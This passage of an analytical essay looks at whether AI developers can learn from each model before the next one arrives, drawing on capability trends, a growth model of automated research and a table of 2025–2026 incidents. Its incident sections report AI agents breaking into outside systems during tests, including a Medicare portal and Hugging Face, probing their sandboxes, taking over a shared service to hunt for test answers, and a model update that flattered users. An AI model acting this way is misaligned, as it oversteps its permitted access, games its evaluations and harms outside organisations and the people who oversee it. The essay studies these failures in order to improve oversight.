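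*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. This suggests that a developer's old forecasts may be unreliable once it changes the data. The relationship between loss and ability also varies greatly from task to task, and ability doesn't always rise as loss falls.

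These methods mostly concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent research finding that this later training often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar amounts of pretraining can perform very differently. Gadre and colleagues did not include later training in their study. Ruan and colleagues predicted the gains from prompting existing models to reason step by step, but training models to reason came afterwards and became one of the main sources of progress.

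### Reasoning models and the general trend

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Researchers can use the index to check whether general capability has stayed on trend since the studies that Google DeepMind cites.

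The best score's rate of increase changed once. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024 and finds a steady rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. If progress did accelerate in April, reasoning models can't fully explain it, because they weren't yet public. But the April date may be too early, since a statistical fit can misplace a change in the trend when a large gain follows soon after.

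Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 points in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September, and o1 scored 142.7 in December. At the older trend of 6 points a year, this 12.7-point gain would have taken more than two years, but it took six months. By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of about 1.6 years, far below the ten-year threshold for a substantial one. Still, a company that had planned its safeguards around the older trend would have faced o1 about nineteen months earlier than expected.

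Since then the index has risen steadily. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, twelve successive records raised it by an average of about 2.2 points each. The largest increase was 6 points, from o1-mini to o1, and no later increase in this period exceeded 3.2. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5. At the trend rate, the index would have risen 3.3 points in that time, so Astra reached its score about a month early. However, the 1.2-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the newest scores, which is around three points in either direction.

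This is the best recent evidence for Google DeepMind's claim about general capabilities. Even a new training method, one of the exceptions Google DeepMind worried about, changed the slope of the index more than it caused a lasting break. But after the slope changed, about twice as much progress happened during the same learning lag.

The regularity also depends partly on the scale. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, it took the logarithm of the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to turn roughly exponential growth into a straight line. This is a reasonable way to detect a change in the growth rate, but equal distances on the graph then represent larger and larger increases in task length. The Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so a steady 14 points a year doesn't imply that danger, or anything else outside the benchmarks, grows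 by equal amounts.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

Scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose from almost zero while the index stayed on trend. The benchmark places an AI system in a game-like environment it has never encountered, without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported the early scores in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

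| Model and month of the score | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.16% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 167 |

Each move added about 30 percentage points, but if one treats the scores as success rates, the first raised the odds of success 86-fold, from about 1:200 to 1:2.3, and the second raised them only fourfold, to 1.7:1. On an S-shaped curve of the kind that Ruan and colleagues fitted, most of the progress between March and September had therefore happened by July, when the best model still failed at most of the benchmark. Progress before March would have been almost invisible on an ordinary graph, where 0.01% and 0.50% both look like zero even though the second is fifty times the first.

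Astra's score of 62.7% came from a standard test that removes a model's record of its own reasoning after every move, so that different companies' models can be compared on equal terms. In another test on the same day, the same model kept that record and scored 99.9%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The software around the model, called a harness, added 37 percentage points, more than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Astra on the standard test.

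With the more generous harness, Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called the model a "meaningful step change", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The foundation does not consider the result proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most real problems.

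The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% took six months, involved several models from two companies, and included a change of software. Calling it a single jump would be misleading, so it doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's claim about near-total jumps. But it does show that limiting increases in scale is not enough. A developer that tested Astra only under the standard conditions would have found that it failed more than a third of the time, while customers with better software could have found that it almost never failed.

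OpenAI designed the features that let Astra keep its reasoning, so the developer knew about the gain. The situation that Google DeepMind called potentially destabilizing would arise if outsiders found something similar for a model already in wide use. Testing each model with the best available software reduces this risk but can't remove it, because developers can't test with software that nobody has written yet.

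Falling costs can have a similar effect. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The gain in score was small, but someone with a fixed budget could now make three attempts for the price of one. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, three attempts produce at least one success 66% of the time. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as when someone tries to break into a computer.

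### A jump confined to a dangerous domain

Computer security is where recent models have departed most clearly from the general trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that results on its cyber tasks had risen well above the earlier trend. The Epoch index showed nothing unusual at the time. A broad index can easily obscure such a change. In a simple average of 37 benchmarks, for example, a 32-point rise on one would raise the average by less than a point.

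OpenAI's own tests suggest another large gain between GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, less than two months later. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives the figures. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software, the score rose from 78.5% to 100%. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and Astra solved 88.0%. With up to four attempts, they solved 68.7% and 99.2%.

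Astra's total score satisfies Google DeepMind's condition that jumps should not be too large, since Sol could already do more than half of the tasks. The results over four attempts are less reassuring. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 96% of them in four attempts. It solved 68.7%, so its failures must have been concentrated in tasks that were largely beyond it. Astra solved nearly all of those. To reach its total of 88.0%, Astra must have solved the remaining 31.3% of tasks at an average rate of at least about 62% per attempt, even if it never failed on the tasks Sol could do.

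On almost a third of the benchmark's tasks, a single new model took performance from no success in four attempts to success in most single attempts. Some of Sol's failures were probably bad luck, and 62% is short of the 90% that Google DeepMind treats as reliable. But this is much closer to the kind of jump Google DeepMind hoped to exclude than the rise from 55.9% to 88.0% suggests, because those figures are averages over all tasks. Averaging over benchmarks hid the rise in cyber skills in the same way.

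Gains like these also cast doubt on the condition that major advances not come too often. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help, and OpenAI's results for Astra followed in September. These were two major advances in the same dangerous domain within about five months. Whether that is too frequent depends on how long developers and software makers need to deal with each one.

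Google DeepMind expects a model's other weaknesses to limit what it can do with one new skill. Astra's jump was narrow, but its other weaknesses were not severe. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, according to Business Standard. It could already do much of the ordinary work involved in an attack, such as installing software and following a plan through many steps. OpenAI also said that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs in Google's browser.

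A narrow skill can also have wide effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks AI was probably responsible for the increase. Many of these discoveries presumably helped defenders, since Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. But a flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who hasn't yet installed the fix, and an attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws.

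How much narrowness limits the danger therefore depends on the domain. Someone using a model that suddenly became excellent at designing pathogens would still need time, materials and practical skill to do the difficult laboratory work. But a working attack on a computer system is software, so anyone who obtains it can copy and reuse it with almost no effort. OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities to a small group of vetted users before release, which it could do because it had tested for those capabilities directly. Neither the general trend nor Astra's place on the Epoch index would have given it a reason to restrict them.

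## How fast progress runs in calendar time

A developer that wants to learn from each model before releasing the next needs to know how much more capable its models become in a month or a year. Scaling studies don't show this, because they relate capability to computation and data. Google DeepMind also deliberately left calendar time out of its assumption of approximate continuity. Once AI does AI research, the pace of progress will depend largely on whether each improvement in AI software speeds up or slows down the next.

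### A model of fully automated research

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* borrows a standard growth model from economics. In it, A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much AI work, and I is the effort that goes into research. The growth rate of A is

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If β is 1, the same effort produces only half the growth rate once the software is twice as efficient.

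While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed amount of computing power, c. Software that is twice as efficient then does twice as much research on the same machines, so I = cA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^g, where g = λ − β + 1

If g equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If g is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. This happens when the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, exceeds 1, which means that the additional AI research more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

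The table works through three cases with β = 1, so that g equals the returns to research.

| Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 times the first doubling |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 times the first doubling |
| 0.83 | 12.5% longer | 18 times the first doubling |

With returns of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first one. Physical limits would stop growth long before that, but the doubling time would fall below the learning lag well before growth reached those limits.

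The length of the first doubling matters as much as the returns. According to a study that Google DeepMind cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months up to 2023. If the first doubling under full automation also took eight months, a thousandfold improvement would take just under four years with returns of 1.2 and twelve years with returns of 0.83. If automation cut the first doubling to one month, the same improvement would take eighteen months with returns of 0.83. Developers could therefore run out of time to learn even if each doubling took longer than the last.

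### How large the returns might be

Nobody has measured the returns to research directly for leading AI models. Google DeepMind relies on estimates from the history of other software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had its best data from computer chess, for which it estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold between slowdown and acceleration is 1, only about 1.1 standard errors higher, so the chess data suggest a slowdown but don't rule out acceleration.

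In four other fields, the 90% intervals were much wider:

- computer vision: 0.82 to 2.42
- reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error: 0.46 to 3.67
- linear programming, a method of optimisation: 0.25 to 3.10
- SAT solvers, which look for solutions to sets of logical conditions: 1.28 to 6.90

Google DeepMind reports that the median estimates in these fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. SAT solvers are an exception, since their whole interval lies above 1, but one favourable result in an unrelated kind of software is little evidence about language models. *Estimating Idea Production* also warns that even the chess data are only weak evidence that research effort drove progress, because the method can't correct for reverse causation, such as progress attracting more effort.

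The ratio alone also doesn't determine how sharply progress would accelerate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses returns of 1.25, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. These values make g equal to 1.08 in the equation above, so each doubling would be about 5% shorter than the last. With the same returns and β at 1, each would be 16% shorter. Progress is faster than exponential in both cases, but a developer would have much longer to notice and respond in the first.

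Google DeepMind acknowledges two simplifications in its model, one that understates the speed of progress and one that overstates it. The model holds computing power fixed, although it will probably grow, and treats thinking as the only input to research, although AI research also depends on experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally, and a fixed stock of computers limits the number of experiments, more efficient AI adds to only half of the research input. In the case with returns of 1.2, g then falls to 0.6, and each doubling takes 32% longer than the last instead of 13% less. Experiments would be less of a constraint if better software also meant they needed less computing power.

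Economists disagree about the outcome as much as these calculations would suggest. William Nordhaus concluded that economic growth of 20% a year is at least a century away. Tom Davidson's model gives a median of three years between AI that can automate 20% of human intellectual work and AI that can automate nearly all of it. That transition involves a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. At the recent pace, with training computation growing fourfold a year and algorithms doubling in efficiency every eight months, the increase would take 3.8 years, so Davidson's forecast requires a pace only about a quarter faster than AI developers are used to.

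### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons show how fast capability has actually grown in calendar time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR (2026) fits the results to a curve equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

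where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The horizon for more reliable work can be much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours, but its 80% horizon was only a little over one hour.

A twelve-hour horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR timed knew as little about each task beforehand as a new hire would, so a twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for twelve hours.

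In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The following January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, since the old ones gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. Progress looked faster since 2024 on both sets of tasks.

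METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026. Its software had penalised steep curves, which flattened them and made the strongest models' 50% horizons look longer than they were. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction is about a month of progress.

The shortage of long tasks adds to the uncertainty. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It estimated the rest, and it calculates that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from twelve hours to about seven. *how to game the metr plot*, a critique on LessWrong, notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell.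 By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable. One of the original method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

These problems affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. If every horizon were half as long as METR reported, the doubling time would be unchanged. Errors that affect only the newest models would change the doubling time, but not enough to remove the trend. For example, if the measured horizon had doubled every 89 days for eighteen months and the last measurement was double the true value, the corrected doubling time would be about 106 days.

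On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that leading models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The older measurements give a similar rate. A rise from twelve hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February to forty with Astra in September would mean a doubling about every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

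### How much capability grows during the learning lag

The table applies the earlier formula for a learning lag L and a doubling time D, 2^(L/D), to METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 3-month lag | Growth during a 6-month lag | Growth during a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
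| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |

Suppose a developer has a learning lag of six months and its newest model can handle tasks of forty hours. At the November rate, the developer has finished learning only from models that could handle tasks of about thirteen hours. Under the old seven-month trend, the figure would be twenty-two hours.

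This gap matters most for faults that depend on how much a model can do by itself, such as carrying out a multi-stage attack. It matters much less for rude answers, which a developer can correct in the same way whether the model's horizon is an hour or a week. The calculation also assumes a constant learning lag, but in practice the lag varies from one fault to another.

Even the fastest doubling time in the table is possible without AI speeding up its own development. If AI did speed up its own development, the doubling time would shorten, and the developer would fall further behind with each new model unless it also learned faster.

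### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies have published many figures on their use of AI in research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. These figures show that AI now does much more of the work, but they don't show how much faster the companies' models improve, because engineers who write eight times as much code may still have to wait for the same experiments.

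METR tried to measure the effect on progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computation, interviews with staff and the results of unreleased models. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the change, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

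At twice the old pace of progress, a six-month learning lag sets Anthropic back as much as a one-year lag did before. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the same lag would be equivalent to about eight months at the old pace.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were below a doubling. In September it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and it later gave 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is two years of progress in one. METR's estimate isn't exactly comparable to that threshold, though, because the threshold uses an earlier baseline.

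METR's conclusion also has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other companies develop AI faster, so outsiders mainly have to trust METR's judgment. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look fast by comparison.

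If METR is right, the acceleration shows up late in public models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one step up with Claude Mythos. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers public models, fits that pattern. Iterative deployment could therefore seem to be following the trend while the company's internal models were already improving faster. Studying internal deployment would warn the developer earlier, but users, governments and competitors would still see the change late.

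### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A faster pace need not lead to runaway growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort effectively rises when AI becomes more capable
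- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one. The economists set the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, about 2.7, raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. The product exceeds one if each additional index point makes research more than about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

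To see whether AI had reached this level, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The true gain was probably lower still, because the staff's estimate was probably too high.

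A feedback loop of this strength can still have a large effect. At 9% per point, a one-point gain from an outside source, such as more computing power, would eventually produce about 0.56 of a point through better research. That would produce another 0.32, and so on, until the feedback died out at a total of about 2.3 points, more than double the original gain. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

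The safety margin in this calculation is uncertain. The productivity gain would have had to be a little over ninefold to reach 15% per point over the same 16 points. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees said that the newest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because people answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates its current value.

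They describe several ways the loop might weaken. AI may help with only some parts of model development, so progress would spurt and then stall on the rest. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For instance, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. But even a temporary spurt could produce several new models during one learning lag, so iterative deployment could fail even without a permanent acceleration.

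Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmark trends describe real work at all. In data from inside OpenAI, he found that the length of tasks AI completes at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend or the forecast *AI 2027* would predict. He argues that real research is messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks with a clear right answer.

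Naam's evidence is a good reason not to equate a forty-hour horizon with being able to do a week of a researcher's work, and it makes full automation of research seem further away. It is less useful for estimating how soon a model will become dangerous. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, so an attacker's tasks can resemble METR's more closely than a researcher's do. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI will accelerate first in areas where people can check results easily, such as programming and mathematics, while other abilities lag. If so, Naam and METR could both be right, and developers would have less time to prepare in computer security than in fields with slower and less certain feedback.

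### Whether AI could speed up safety work as well

Google DeepMind expects AI to take over most safety work as well, which could in principle solve the problem of acceleration. If capability and safety research both became ten times as fast, developers would take ten times as many steps in a year but learn from each one ten times as quickly, so calendar time would matter much less.

This requires every slow part of learning to become faster, including human decisions. Suppose a developer has a six-month learning lag, of which four months are analysis and programming that AI can do and two months are human review and decisions. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the lag falls to 2.4 months. But if capability research has also become ten times as fast, capabilities advance as much in those 2.4 months as they used to in two years, which is four times as much as they advanced during the original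 lag. Even if AI did its part instantly, the two months of human work would remain, so safety work could keep up only until capability research was three times as fast.

Human review can take up most of the time in an otherwise largely automatic process, as it does in METR's evaluations. The roughly one thousand test runs for a model should take about a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks, partly to repair technical failures and partly because several people check suspicious runs for cheating. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by only about 9% in two weeks, so the delay is tolerable at present. If progress were ten times as fast, the horizon would grow 2.4-fold in the same two weeks.

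AI would also have to be as helpful for safety research as for capability research, and there is some evidence that it isn't yet. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task much closer to safety research than ordinary programming. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Much capability research can also be checked this way, since a developer can measure whether a new method raises a benchmark score. It is harder to measure whether an evaluation would catch a danger nobody has seen yet.

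Some safety work may speed up along with capability research. AI can already help with safety tasks that have a clear result, such as finding flaws in software or trying to get past a model's safeguards. But a developer that accelerated only these tasks would find familiar problems faster without becoming equally quick at recognising new ones.

Finally, developers would have to trust the AI that does this work. Google DeepMind describes the handover of research to AI as a period of elevated risk in which decisions are quick by human standards, and it wants methods that let people check the AI's work efficiently. Even efficient checking limits the speed of research. If checking a piece of research takes a person a tenth as long as doing it, the work can become at most ten times as fast while the same number of people check everything.

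A developer needs strong evidence that its AI is trustworthy before it removes people from the learning process, and much of that evidence comes from people checking what the AI does. The developer therefore has to gather the evidence while people can still keep up with the AI. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use their models mainly as assistants, but also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

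## Whether lessons from one model arrived before the next

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several cases in which a model did something wrong, including dates that help estimate the learning lag.

In the table, a developer has detected a problem once it recognises that something has gone wrong, and has disclosed it once it tells the people affected or the public. The developer can start correcting the problem after detection, but other people usually can't act until disclosure. The last column lists newer models from the same company.

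| Case | Occurred | Detected | Disclosed | What changed | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update that made GPT-4o flatter its users | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | Week of 28 April | OpenAI withdrew the update from 28 April and promised tests for flattery | None before the withdrawal |
| Long-running OpenAI model in internal use | Before July 2026 | No date given | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, then restored limited access | Unclear without dates |
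| Anthropic models intruding on three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | Organisations from 27 July, public on 30 July | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and later resumed them with more monitoring | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, before disclosure |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Agency on 10 September, public in late September | OpenAI began to monitor training in real time and to notify victims sooner | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, before disclosure |
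| Early signs of the Hugging Face breach | 20 April to 4 July 2026 | From 26 May | 26 August | OpenAI made partial repairs on 5 and 6 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, before disclosure |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened isolation and monitoring | GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after the pause |
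| Unauthorised internet access in an OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work | None before disclosure |

### A fault that users could see

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw from early use and feedback by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The correction came well before any stronger model, as iterative deployment requires.

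OpenAI could act this quickly because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations and the older version was still available. But many people saw the fault. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI couldn't take back advice the model had already given.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the release process included no test for it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that concerns about behaviour could block a release even if nobody could measure them precisely. It also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal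 advice, which would have been hard to discover without public use.

### Intrusions that nobody was looking for

Detection took much longer when no user was there to complain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The tests involved fictional targets, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the test environment.

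The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to begin searching its records on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been available for about three months before anyone looked for it. At the recent rate, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Of the 141,006 runs it later searched, six involved an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. A random sample would have had to cover about 39% of the runs, or some 55,000, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Small samples are good for finding common faults, but they will usually miss faults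 this rare, even serious ones.

In one of the cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Even a complete daily review would have been too slow to prevent this. Only monitoring that could interrupt the test as it ran would have done so.

OpenAI was also slow to find an intrusion in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The company had documented the intrusion by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened. The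 Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that this discovery too came from a review that followed the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI then waited four more weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

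There are signs that OpenAI applied this lesson. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon saying that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said this had let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. The Medicare notification had taken twelve weeks. It isn't clear whether the 48 hours began with the intrusion or with its discovery, but either way OpenAI told the victim much sooner.

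### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into its systems to look for the answers to the test. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report by OpenAI shows that the company had several earlier chances to learn that this could happen:

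- *20 April*: an agent used a shared internal service in a way OpenAI had not intended, the first known case of its kind.
- *26 May*: agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed such behaviour.
- *27 June*: a security alert led staff to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that it wasn't necessary to stop it.
- *4–6 July*: the agents' activity made the shared service fail. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, and repaired it.
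- *7 July*: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- *8 July*: agents reached the internet again, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the breach. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how much it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. Slower progress would have given them more time, but would not by itself have made them stop the test on 27 June.

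The repairs of early July did not address the underlying cause. OpenAI later reviewed its models' training and found that they had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, especially when the tools they needed were missing or broken, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. The test gave them many reasons to keep probing, since 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The repairs left the tendency in place, and the agents found another flaw in two days. Sceptics in the debate over *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* had worried about this kind of patching.

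Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July.

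OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to stop the test if staff had acted on the alert. OpenAI therefore now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, a rule that directly addresses the decision of 27 June.

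### Corrections that came before the next release

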